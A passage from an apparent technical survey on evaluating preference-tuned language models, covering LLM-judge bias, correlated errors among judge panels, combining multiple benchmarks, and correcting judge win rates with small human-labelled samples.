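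The range of model sizes probably explains much of the difference. The 23 include models with two billion parameters and one with 405 billion, and larger models tend to be better at everything. Kearns statistically analysed the results of 4,395 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and concluded that the main factor behind their scores was apparently a proxy for size. A tuned model and its parent are the same size, so IFEval cannot rank them by differences in size.

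### Ranking models by how well they judge

Liu and colleagues also built a benchmark, AlignEval, which ranks models without using anything they write for users. It is based on the idea that models which recognise good answers also tend to produce them.

GPT-4o produced the answer key by comparing 15 models' answers to Arena-Hard questions with a fixed opponent's answers, judging each pair in both orders. The researchers discarded the half of the comparisons on which GPT-4o's verdict changed with the order, then kept one order of each remaining pair, which left 2,671 pairs. A new model judges these pairs, and its score is the kappa between its verdicts and GPT-4o's. A second version of the key uses verdicts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

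The ranking of the 23 models by this score correlated with Arena's at 0.86 for the GPT-4o key and 0.89 for the Claude key, close to Arena-Hard's 0.91. Testing a new model involves no commercial judge fees, while on Arena-Hard they come to about $20. Averaging each model's ranks on AlignEval and IFEval raised the correlation to 0.95 with either key. IFEval alone reached 0.92, and averaging it with Arena-Hard also gave 0.95, so AlignEval's main advantage is its low cost.

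The score is repeatable, as on any test with fixed answers, but the answer key consists of one judge's preferences. The key based on GPT-4o's preferences ranked an earlier version of GPT-4o second, and the key based on Claude's ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first. Liu and colleagues also warn that a developer could raise a model's score by training it to judge, without improving its answers.

AlignEval might mismeasure the effect of preference tuning, which aims to change what a model writes and might not change its ability to judge at the same rate. Small models can also fail the judging task altogether. Llama 3 8B's kappa with GPT-4o was only 0.06, lower than those of all five models that Arena's voters ranked below it. A developer tuning a model of that size would learn little from AlignEval.

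### Is the judge wrong, or are the tests too narrow?

In the Magpie result, the judge may be wrongly rewarding a smooth style when the answers have not improved, or it may be measuring something people do want, such as clarity or a suitable tone, which the fixed-answer tests were not designed to measure. A loss of 1.8 points on knowledge questions does not show that the model's answers to ordinary requests became less accurate.

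*Style Outweighs Substance* favours the first explanation, and its experiment with deliberate errors gives some support, since factual errors lowered a model's score only slightly. The eight-model correlations are also weak evidence for it. If Arena-Hard's judge simply captured what people want, its scores should correlate with HELM about as strongly as human votes do, but the correlation was 0.40 for the judge and 0.68 for the votes. However, people largely confirmed GPT-4's preference for the tuned UltraLM model over older OpenAI models, which counts against this explanation.

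An experiment could separate the explanations by having people compare the Magpie model's answers before and after DPO, on the same prompts that the judge saw. One group would vote quickly, as Arena's visitors do. Another would first check the facts, with sources and enough time. If the judge prefers the tuned model on 76% of prompts, these invented results would lead to different conclusions:

| Quick votes for the tuned model | Votes after checking | Conclusion |
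|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | The judge prefers something that people do not care about |
| 75% | 50% | Judge and voters both overlook errors in persuasive answers |
| 75% | 75% | The answers improved in ways that the fixed-answer tests miss |

Only the votes after checking separate the second case from the third.

Frick and colleagues came closest to the first half of this experiment when they collected votes on DPO-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Voters only narrowly preferred even the best version to the model it was tuned from. That model had already gone through preference tuning, so it had less room for improvement than the Magpie model.

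## Whether several measures count as independent evidence

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues recommended testing chat models on both judged and fixed-answer benchmarks, because no single benchmark in their study could determine a model's quality. They wanted coverage, since a developer needs to know both what a model knows, which MMLU tests, and how well it converses, which a judge assesses. Researchers who compare tuned models often use several measures to confirm a single claim instead. They reason that if the new model does better on the reward-model score, MT-Bench, the win rate and a leaderboard, people probably do prefer it.

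This argument has four premises:

1. Each measure carries some information about what people prefer.
2. The measures' errors are at least partly independent.
3. The measures aim at the same thing, or the evaluator can interpret the differences between them.
4. The evaluator decided how to read the results before seeing them.

All four measures can distinguish a good model from a poor one, but between close models a measure may provide no information, as when GPT-6 Luna identified the Arena voters' favourite no better than chance. Even an informative measure can make an average less accurate. Suppose one measure's errors have a variance of 1 and another's have a variance of 4. If the errors are independent, their average has a variance of (1 + 4) / 4 = 1.25, so the better measure is more accurate alone.

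### Correlated errors and shared bias

If k measures each have an error variance of s², and the errors of any two have a correlation of c, the variance of their average is

s² (1 + (k − 1)c) / k

The formula adds k variances of s² and k(k − 1) covariances of cs², then divides by k². The effective number of measures is k / (1 + (k − 1)c), which is how many independent measures would give an equally accurate average. For four measures:

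| Error correlation | Variance of the average | Typical error | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 s² | 0.50 s | 4.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.55 s² | 0.74 s | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 s² | 0.96 s | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.4, even an unlimited number of measures would be worth only 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 independent ones.

Researchers often point out that all their measures favour the new model, but they rarely average them. If two models are equally good and four measures err independently, all four will favour the new one by chance 6% of the time. If the errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.4, this rises to 17%.

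Averaging measures does not reduce a bias they all share, and it can make that bias more misleading. Suppose each measure estimates a win rate with a standard error of 4 points and overstates it by 3 points on average. The 95% interval from one measure contains the true win rate 88% of the time. If the random errors are independent, averaging more measures narrows the interval, so it contains the true win rate 68% of the time with four measures and only 15% with sixteen.

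Scores alone cannot reveal a bias that all the evaluators share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this by showing that every score stays the same if any amount is added to an answer's true quality and subtracted from every evaluator's error. If four measures each show a gain of 5 points, the scores fit a real gain of 5 just as well as no gain and a shared error of 5. Disagreement between measures shows only the errors they do not share. Detecting a shared error requires outside evidence, such as human labels.

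### Nine judges and about two effective votes

The best measurements of error correlation come from panels of judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on three datasets. For MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. For AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when its answer differed from the most common human label.

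On MNLI the nine judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, so the effective number of judges was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Kohli also simulated a panel whose members had the same error rates on items of similar difficulty but erred independently.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
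|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the panel's majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy with independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

On the three datasets with 100 labels per item, the panel fell 8 to 22 points short of the independent prediction. The RewardBench column is the most relevant to tuned models because the judges there chose between two answers to a prompt, as they do for a win rate. Their errors were slightly more correlated on RewardBench than on the sentence tasks.

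The comparison with the best single judge is a little unfair to the panel, because nobody can identify the best judge without human labels, and Kohli picked it using the same items on which it was scored. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so using the panel instead of a judge picked at random would have gained a developer about 4.5 points on average.

An effective number of nine is also too high a standard for nine judges, because nine people would not reach it. Even people who label independently tend to be "wrong" on the same items, since some items are more ambiguous than others. Kohli estimated an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 for ten people, depending on the dataset. The same formula gives about 3.9 to 5.5 for nine people, so the effective number for the nine judges was roughly 40 to 65% of that for a human panel of the same size.

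Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The average error correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number to 1.94. Kohli also tried weighting the judges by accuracy and using a statistical model of their mistakes, but these methods closed at most 11% of the gap to the independent prediction. Removing a judge improved the panel in six of nine cases, and removing Gemini raised accuracy by 1.3 points.

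### Errors or defensible minority readings

Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable. If 55 people choose one label and 45 another, a panel that unanimously picks the second agrees with almost half of them. Kohli's data partly support this objection. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the most ambiguous third, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer.

But ambiguity cannot explain most of the correlation. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number rose only to 2.67. The effective number was even lower on RewardBench, which marks one answer in each pair as better. A minority reading also distorts a win rate if every judge adopts it. When 35% of people prefer model B's answer on a prompt and all nine judges choose it, the panel counts a full win for B.

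Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, took the objection into account by comparing the panel's votes with the full distribution of human labels. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% the third, a panel does best when its votes split the same way. On the same three datasets, 32 judges matched the human distribution as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen people would. Adding unlimited judges of the same kind would raise these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

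Judges can do poorly by this standard even if they always choose the most common human label. If all 32 judges did so, they would match the human distribution on an item with a 60–30–10 split only about as well as two people would, because none of them would choose the less common labels. The result is therefore more relevant to estimating what share of people prefer a model than to deciding which model most people prefer.

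Li and colleagues also found that they could improve a panel of the five or seven most accurate judges by replacing one or two of them with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. The new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate and their errors were more varied, because the strongest judges had largely duplicated one another. They chose the replacements on the same items they used to score the panels, so the gains would probably be smaller on new items.

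### Juries and judges of a different design

Sampling one judge several times adds even less independent evidence than using different judges. When Yang and colleagues ran Qwen3 judges repeatedly, the correlation between the runs' errors was 0.94 to 0.97, so five runs were worth at most 1.05 independent votes. For MiniMax models, the correlation was 0.66 to 0.71, so five runs were worth about 1.3 votes. Juries that mixed different models also performed worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

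Judges with different designs can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three ordinary LLM judges with two decision models, which output probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. All five rated essays, chat replies and other texts against written criteria. For each of seven sets of ratings, the researchers took the 12 errors about which one of the decision models, Jev, was most confident. The LLM judges gave the same wrong rating in 96.0% of their 252 verdicts on these items. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the expected figure would have been 50.3%, based on how often the judges gave that rating elsewhere. For the most confident errors of the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

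The 96% applies only to Jev's most confident errors, many of which were on items where the human raters disagreed. Across all of Jev's errors the excess was smaller: 19 to 34 points on six of the seven sets and 9 on the other. The human ratings may also follow conventions that the written criteria left out, in which case any careful reader of the criteria would make the same "mistakes". When the verdicts were pooled, no jury significantly beat its most accurate member in any of the researchers' conditions.

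### Panels that did better than a single judge

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) is the usual citation in favour of panels. It combined three small judges, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-3.5 and Command R, and compared the panel with GPT-4. The first three columns give the kappa between each judge and human annotators on question-answering tasks. The last column gives the rank correlation between each judge's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's.

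| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Arena ranking (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.667 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.722 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.730 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.676 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.778 |

The panel beat GPT-4 everywhere, but so did Haiku, one of its members. On Natural Questions, the panel's kappa was 0.136 higher than GPT-4's, and Haiku's alone was 0.122 higher. GPT-4 did poorly there partly because of its prompt, and its kappa rose to 0.725 when Verga and colleagues told it not to overthink. Compared with its best member, the panel's kappa was 0.014 and 0.004 higher on two tasks and 0.006 lower on the third. The panel did better on the Arena ranking, although that ranking covered few models.

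The panel did reduce biases its members did not share. Each judge scored its own answers most leniently, and pooling the scores diluted this bias. If one of three judges overrates a model by 9 points and the others rate it correctly, the average is only 3 points too high. On one task, the gap between judge and human accuracy scores had a standard deviation across models of 6.1 points for GPT-3.5 and 2.2 for the panel. The panel also cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4 Turbo.

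Other panels have outperformed all their members despite correlated errors. One is the panel in *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data for online shops. Its 21 judge configurations had an average error correlation of 0.36 and an effective number of about 2.6. Because that number is above one, combining the judges can help when no member is much better than the rest. Afrin and Shihab used five evaluators to choose among 32 solutions to each mathematics problem. The average of all five picked a correct solution about 3 points more often than a typical single evaluator did, but its lead over the best one was within the margin of error.

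A combination can also learn how much weight to give each judge. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) had ten judges each score a different quality, such as truthfulness or conciseness. They then trained a small neural network to predict an overall rating from the ten scores. The network explained 57.8% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 49.8% for the plain average and 35.3% for the best single judge.

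Much of that advantage over one judge comes from coverage, since a judge that scores only conciseness predicts overall quality poorly even if it makes no errors. The ratings also came from a language model that played 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. Sprejer and colleagues therefore showed that judges can predict a language model's simulated preferences, and they name the lack of human ratings as a limitation. Distorting the judges' scores hurt the learned combination less than the plain average, but biased training ratings made its predictions much worse, because a learned combination picks up any bias in the ratings it is trained to predict.

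### From panels to the four measures

These experiments measure errors on single items, but a comparison of two models also depends on which model the errors favour. If every judge gets the same 20 of 100 prompts wrong, and ten of those errors favour each model, every judge's win rate will be correct even though the judges' errors are perfectly correlated.

Independent errors, by contrast, can all favour one model, and then it matters how the evaluator combines the results. Suppose people prefer A on 50 prompts and B on 50, and each of nine judges wrongly gives B a random fifth of the prompts that A should win. Every judge reports a 60% win rate for B, so the average of the nine is also 60%. A majority vote on each prompt puts B at about 51%, because five of the nine judges rarely make the same error. But the four measures usually run on different prompts, so an evaluator can't take a vote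 on each prompt and has to compare totals, which leaves in place any error that favours the same model on every measure.

Whether the measures' errors favour the same model depends largely on what the measures have in common:

| Pair of measures | What they often share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench score and pairwise win rate | The judge | Prompts, and scores instead of choices |
| Reward-model score and either judged measure | A language model that labelled the reward model's training data and also acts as judge | How the evaluator produces its score |
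| Reward-model score and human-vote leaderboard | Voters, if the reward model learned from Arena votes | Prompts |
| Judged measure and human-vote leaderboard | A taste for length and formatting; in Arena-Hard, the source of the prompts | Who decides |
| Fixed-answer benchmark and any of the others | Usually no labels, judge or voters | What counts as good |

Results from Zheng and colleagues give a rough error correlation for the first pair. They converted GPT-4's single-answer scores into choices and compared these with its pairwise verdicts on the same MT-Bench questions. Excluding ties, each method agreed with human labellers on 85% of first-turn items. If their errors had been independent, the two methods would have agreed on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of items. They agreed on 97%, which implies an error correlation of about 0.88. An MT-Bench score and a win rate from the same judge would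 then count as 2 / 1.88 = 1.06 independent measures.

The 0.88 is probably too high, because the three agreement figures cover slightly different items and each human label is one person's vote. When that person has an unusual opinion, both methods are marked wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove that independent noise in the reference always has this effect, which makes it indistinguishable from an error the evaluators share. An MT-Bench score and an AlpacaEval win rate come from different prompts, so they share less random error, but the judge's habits still affect both.

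Using another company's judge for one of the two measures is an improvement, though perhaps a small one. On the Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude agreed with one another on 94 to 96% of items without ties. Each agreed with the voters on 83 to 87%, so if their errors had been independent, they would have agreed with one another on only 72 to 75%.

For reward models, shared labels are the main concern. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports that 13 judges had an average correlation of 0.49 on two datasets with human labels and 0.71 on UltraFeedback, which has GPT-4 labels. It attributes the difference to the GPT-4 labels. But the figures appear to be correlations between the judges' scores, which do not depend on the reference labels. Scores also correlate more strongly when the answers differ more in quality, and UltraFeedback's answers come from 17 models of very different ability. The higher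 figure is therefore weak evidence of shared errors.

A judge can also share errors with the model it evaluates. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider. A judge that gets a question wrong will accept the same wrong answer from another model. When two models are compared, these shared errors favor the one whose mistakes more closely match the judge's.

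No published study appears to have measured how errors correlate across all four kinds of measure. Two studies come closest. One is the rubric experiment, whose decision models, like reward models, write no text. The other is Zheng and colleagues' comparison of two methods with one judge. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combines reward models with LLM judges, but to decide whether answers are correct, not which ones people prefer.

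Suppose the MT-Bench score and the win rate come from one judge and their errors correlate at 0.88, while the reward model's errors correlate at 0.4 with each. The average correlation is 0.56, so the three measures count as roughly 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 independent ones. If using a second judge for one of the first two measures lowered the 0.88 to 0.4, the three would count as roughly 1.7. The 0.4 for the reward model is an assumption taken from the judge panels, and the true value could be much higher if the reward model learned from the judge's own labels.

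### Different targets

Fixed-answer benchmarks are the most independent of the four measures, partly because they measure something other than human preference. A higher mathematics score is evidence of better mathematics, but it is little evidence that people prefer the model's travel advice. The most direct measures of preference are the most likely to share judges, labels or tastes. Human votes on the tuned model's own answers come closest to being both independent and direct, but most research models never appear on a human-vote leaderboard.

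*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) borrows an analysis from psychology, where researchers measure several traits by several methods. The analysis treats each observed result as the sum of the trait, an effect of the method, and noise. A trait is probably real if two methods give similar results for it, but if one method gives similar results for different traits, the method may be producing the similarity.

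For tuned models, judged benchmarks and human votes tend to agree with each other more than with fixed-answer tests. The first two measure preference by comparing answers, while fixed-answer tests measure correctness with a key. Because the trait and the method both differ, these data cannot show which causes the split. An evaluator could separate them by asking the judge only which answer is correct, on questions that also have a key. If the judge's correctness verdicts followed its preferences more closely than the key, the method would be the cause.

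Until someone has separated them, averaging a preference measure with a knowledge test is hard to justify. A model that gains 6 points in win rate and loses 6 in mathematics has an average change of zero, which hides both results. SOS-Bench reports a similar pattern, in which DPO made three models more attractive to the judge but slightly less knowledgeable. Reporting the two changes separately shows developers the trade-off, which they can then accept or reject.

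### Choosing the rule afterwards

More measures also give a developer more chances to find a favourable one. If a new model and the old one are equally good and four measures err independently, at least one measure will favour the new model 94% of the time. Requiring statistical significance lowers that chance, but not enough. With a two-sided test at the 5% level, each measure has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing a significant gain, and four independent measures have a 9.6% chance of producing at least one. If the developer tests five tuning settings on four measures, there are 20 results to choose from and the chance rises to 40%.

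Requiring all four measures to agree can miss a real improvement. Suppose the new model is better, each measure has an 80% chance of showing it, and the measures' errors are independent. All four will show the improvement only 41% of the time, while at least three will show it 82% of the time. If the two models are equally good, requiring three of the four would wrongly show an improvement less than once in 10,000 comparisons. Correlated errors make this mistake more common, so a developer who uses the same judge for two measures should count them as one.

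Any of these rules can be reasonable if the developer commits to it before running the tests, including what to do with a measure that turns out to be unsuitable. Qu and colleagues had a fair reason to leave Arena-Hard out of their main results, but readers cannot tell whether they would still have left it out if their tuned models had done well on it.

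## Combining the measures and checking them against human labels

Suppose a developer has tuned model A into model B and wants to know whether B should replace A. The procedure below sets out how to interpret the results before anyone sees them. It ends with a check against human labels, because automatic scores cannot reveal an error they all share.

1. State the claim. "B is better" is too vague to test. "On our users' prompts, people choose B's answer more than half the time, with a tie counting as half" specifies the prompts, the people and the quantity.
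2. Choose measures with different known errors. A direct comparison of B with A addresses the claim, and a fixed-answer benchmark checks for lost knowledge. A reward model helps if its labels come from a different source.
3. Take a judge unrelated to the training data. It should not be the model that wrote or rated the training answers, or a close relative of that model.
4. Judge every pair in both orders.
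5. Report an interval with each result. If the claim is about a tuning method and not one model, the interval has to cover several training runs.
6. Fix the decision rule, including what happens if the measures disagree or one of them turns out to be unsuitable.
7. Collect a human-labelled sample. Draw the prompts at random from those in the claim, and hide which model wrote which answer.

Extra judges cannot replace the last step, since the nine judges that Kohli tested carried about as much information as two independent ones.

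The number of labels needed depends on the gain the developer hopes to detect. If people truly prefer B on 60% of prompts, about 200 labels give an 80% chance that the 95% confidence interval will exclude a tie. If they prefer B on 54%, the same chance requires about 1,200 labels.

Labelling more prompts is usually better than collecting several labels for each. With one label on each of 300 prompts, the standard error of the win rate is about 2.9 points. With three labels on each of 100 prompts, it is about 4.3 points, assuming people agree as often as the MT-Bench labellers did. Repeated labels are still useful for testing the judge.

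### Testing the judge

Norman and colleagues turned their 2026 audit into a "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol", a set of five checks to make before using a judge:

1. Correct for chance. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha beside raw agreement, and treat the corrected figure as the main one.
2. Swap positions. Judge pairs in both orders and report how far the first position's share of wins is from 50%.
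3. Replicate. Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0, with caching off.
4. Cross-validate. Use at least two benchmarks, one labelled for preference and one for correctness.
5. Look for consistent bias. If reliability between reruns exceeds 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

These checks are easy to run and would catch a judge like Qwen 3 8B, which repeated its verdicts almost perfectly but often changed them when the order of the answers changed. The limit of 0.10 is lenient, though. DeepSeek V3.2 passes with a position bias of 0.094, which means one position won about 59% of the time.

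A judge can pass all five checks and still be wrong about A and B. The protocol relies on public benchmarks, so it does not test for preference leakage or cover the developer's own prompts. Norman and colleagues also advise placing less emphasis on length bias under standard pairwise prompts. That advice is risky for preference-tuned models, whose answers often become much longer during tuning.

A developer also cannot tell from a kappa of 0.48 whether the judge is good enough to replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test that gives a yes-or-no answer and requires at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items.

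The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares that annotator with the judge. On each item, whichever of the two agrees better with the remaining annotators gets credit, and both get credit if they tie. The judge succeeds against the annotator if its share of credits is significantly above the annotator's share minus a margin. This margin reflects the higher cost of human labels and ranges from 0.1 for crowd workers to 0.2 for experts. The judge passes if, after a correction for multiple tests, it succeeds against at least half of the annotators.

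*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that at least one of six models passed its test on nine of ten datasets with at least one prompting method. MT-Bench was among the hardest datasets, and with a plain prompt none of the six models succeeded against any of its three experts. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority verdict on 68% of items, while the experts agreed with one another on 66%, so comparing these percentages alone would have made GPT-4o look like a good replacement for an expert.

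Even a judge as good as the experts could have failed by chance, because each expert had labelled only about 82 items and most items had just two labels. The failure therefore does not prove that the models judged worse than the experts, but it also gives developers no evidence that a judge can replace a person.

The test requires the same people to label all the items, so it can't be used on most crowdsourced data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each item, replaces one label with the judge's, and measures how much the panel's agreement changes. By default, the judge's labels may increase disagreement, which is 1 minus alpha, by at most 10%. If the human panel has an alpha of 0.45, its disagreement is 0.55 and may rise to 0.605. The mixed panel therefore needs an alpha above 0.395, with enough data to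 rule out a lower value.

Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset with step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 when each judge used its best prompt. Success depended mainly on the task, which supports testing a judge on the task at hand. About 100 items were often enough. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test if human agreement is below 0.2, because the labels then contain little shared signal for the judge to preserve.

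Both tests evaluate individual labels, and a judge that does well on them can still distort a win rate. Under the 2025 test, the ideal judge always gives the majority's answer, which can greatly overstate the preferred model's win rate. To find such errors, the developer has to compare the judge's win rate with a human win rate for the same two models.

### Correcting a win rate with human labels

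A small human-labelled sample can correct a large set of judge verdicts. The method, called prediction-powered inference, combines three averages:

estimate = human mean on the sample + w × (judge's mean on the large set − judge's mean on the sample)

The human mean keeps the estimate centred on what people prefer. The term in brackets adjusts for chance in which prompts were sampled. If the judge picks B more often on the sample than on the large set, the sample probably contains prompts that suit B, so the human mean should be lowered. The weight w sets the size of the adjustment.

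In this invented case, there are no ties:

| Who judged | Prompts | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, large set | 2,000 | 58% |
| Judge, sample of other prompts | 200 | 60% |
| People, same sample | 200 | 53% |

The judge and people disagree on 60 prompts, or 30% of the sample. The judge chooses B on 37 of these, and people choose B on the other 23.

With w = 1, the estimate is 53 + 58 − 60 = 51%. Its standard error is

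√( 0.58 × 0.42 / 2,000 + (0.30 − 0.07²) / 200 ) = 4.0 points

where 0.07 is the gap between the judge's and people's win rates on the sample. The human labels alone have a standard error of √(0.53 × 0.47 / 200) = 3.5 points, so the full correction has made the estimate less precise. The judge disagrees with people so often that it adds more noise than it removes.

*PPI++* (2023) solved this problem by making the weight adjustable. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the plain correction. For a sample of n prompts and a large set of N, the best weight is

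w = covariance of human and judge verdicts / ( (1 + n/N) × variance of judge verdicts )

People and the judge both choose B on 83 of the 200 prompts, so the covariance is 0.415 − 0.53 × 0.60 = 0.097. The variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, so the best weight is 0.097 / (1.1 × 0.24) = 0.37.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 58.0% | 1.1 | 55.8% to 60.2% |
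| People alone | 53.0% | 3.5 | 46.1% to 59.9% |
| Corrected, w = 1 | 51.0% | 4.0 | 43.2% to 58.8% |
| Corrected, w = 0.37 | 52.3% | 3.3 | 45.9% to 58.7% |

The best estimate does not show which model people prefer. The judge's verdicts alone appear to show that they prefer B, but the narrow interval around that result does not account for the judge's bias. The developer would need about 233 human labels to match the best estimate's precision without the judge, so the 2,200 judge verdicts added as much precision as about 33 more human labels.

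These numbers are in line with other results. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences between chat models 68% of the time. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tested corrections on three model pairs with true win rates between 45% and 52%. When the judge's bias was substantial, the uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true win rate. The corrected intervals contained it about as often as they should.

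The correction depends on people labelling a random sample of prompts. The prompts on which two judges disagree do not represent the rest, but a developer might prefer to have people label those. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) handles this selective labelling by weighting each label by the inverse of its chance of being collected. If disputed prompts are four times as likely to be labelled, each of their labels counts a quarter as much. The method also lowers the judge's weight to about zero where its verdicts do little to reduce the variance.

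Another type of correction starts from the judge's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses sensitivity, here the share of B's true wins that the judge recognises, and specificity, the same share for A's. If people prefer B on a share θ of prompts, the judge should report

sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

In the invented case, sensitivity is 83/106 = 78% and specificity is 57/94 = 61%. Setting the formula equal to 58% and solving for θ gives 48%, with a standard error of almost 9 points. The estimate is imprecise because it uses the sample only to estimate the error rates and ignores the sample's human win rate of 53%.

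Error rates are more useful when the proportion of wins differs between the labelled items and the large set, but only if the judge errs at the same rates on both, which is doubtful if the labels come from another pair of models. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds error rates into its estimate and allows them to vary between groups of items. It notes that most evaluation pipelines still treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or apply only informal fixes.

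### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out the most that any such correction can achieve. If ρ is the correlation between human and judge verdicts, each human label can count for at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, however many verdicts the judge gives. In the invented case, ρ is 0.40 and the limit is 1.19. Even millions of verdicts would have been worth only about 37 extra labels.

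Their best-known result concerns a judge that is no better than the model it judges. Such a judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed. The proof assumes that

- each human label is a yes or a no;
- the developer draws the labelled items at random;
- the method is unbiased and treats the judge as a black box;
- the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds.

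The last assumption fits tests of correctness. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge grades only 88% of those answers accurately, the judge makes more mistakes than the model, so the model's errors are hard to distinguish from the judge's.

The assumption does not fit a close comparison between A and B. B's "success" there is its win rate of about 53%, and a judge that agrees with people on 70% of prompts exceeds it. The halving limit therefore does not apply, but the correlation formula still does. If the models are about equal and the judge errs equally in both directions, ρ is twice the agreement minus one:

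| Agreement with people | Correlation | Most that one human label can count for |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.40 | 1.2 labels |
| 80% | 0.60 | 1.6 labels |
| 85% | 0.70 | 2.0 labels |
| 95% | 0.90 | 5.3 labels |

A judge with the often-quoted 85% agreement would halve the number of human labels needed, while one with the 70% agreement found on closely matched models would save about 16%. Dorner and colleagues calculated the limit on this saving for GPT-4 using MT-Bench's human votes. It was below a factor of two for all six models, though close to two for some. On MMLU, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

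The developer also cannot estimate a judge's bias once and reuse it for later models. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and marks other models by whether they agree with its answers. Model X gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model Y gets the same 80 right plus 15 more. X disagrees with the judge on 5 questions, so it scores 95 instead of 85. Y disagrees on 15, so it scores 85 instead of 95 and ranks below X. Dorner and colleagues prove that the judge always reverses the order when every model is right wherever the judge is right.

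A judge can reduce the number of labels needed even further if judging is easier than the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit on this reduction rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts also helps, though on MMLU the reduction stayed below a factor of two for models about as strong as the judge or stronger.

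### Reading a published table

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reported a wider range of measures than most tuning papers. Its method, SPPO, trains a model in rounds against its own previous version. In each round, the model writes five answers to every prompt. PairRM, a small preference model, compares the answers, and training raises the probability of the best one and lowers that of the worst.

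They started from Mistral 7B and compared SPPO with repeated rounds of DPO and of IPO, a variant with a different loss. They also tested Snorkel, a model that another group had tuned from the same parent with DPO and PairRM. These are the results after three rounds:

| Measure | Mistral, before tuning | DPO | Snorkel (DPO) | IPO | SPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 17.1% | 22.3% | 26.4% | 20.1% | 28.5% |
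| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 14.7% | 23.4% | 30.2% | 22.5% | 31.0% |
| Answer length (characters) | 1,676 | 2,189 | 2,736 | 2,760 | 2,163 |
| MT-Bench | 7.51 | 7.09 | 7.58 | – | 7.59 |
| Arena-Hard | 12.6 | – | 20.7 | – | 23.3 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, average | 65.7 | 64.5 | 66.3 | 64.7 | 66.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 41.9 | 32.3 | 36.8 | 37.5 | 42.7 |

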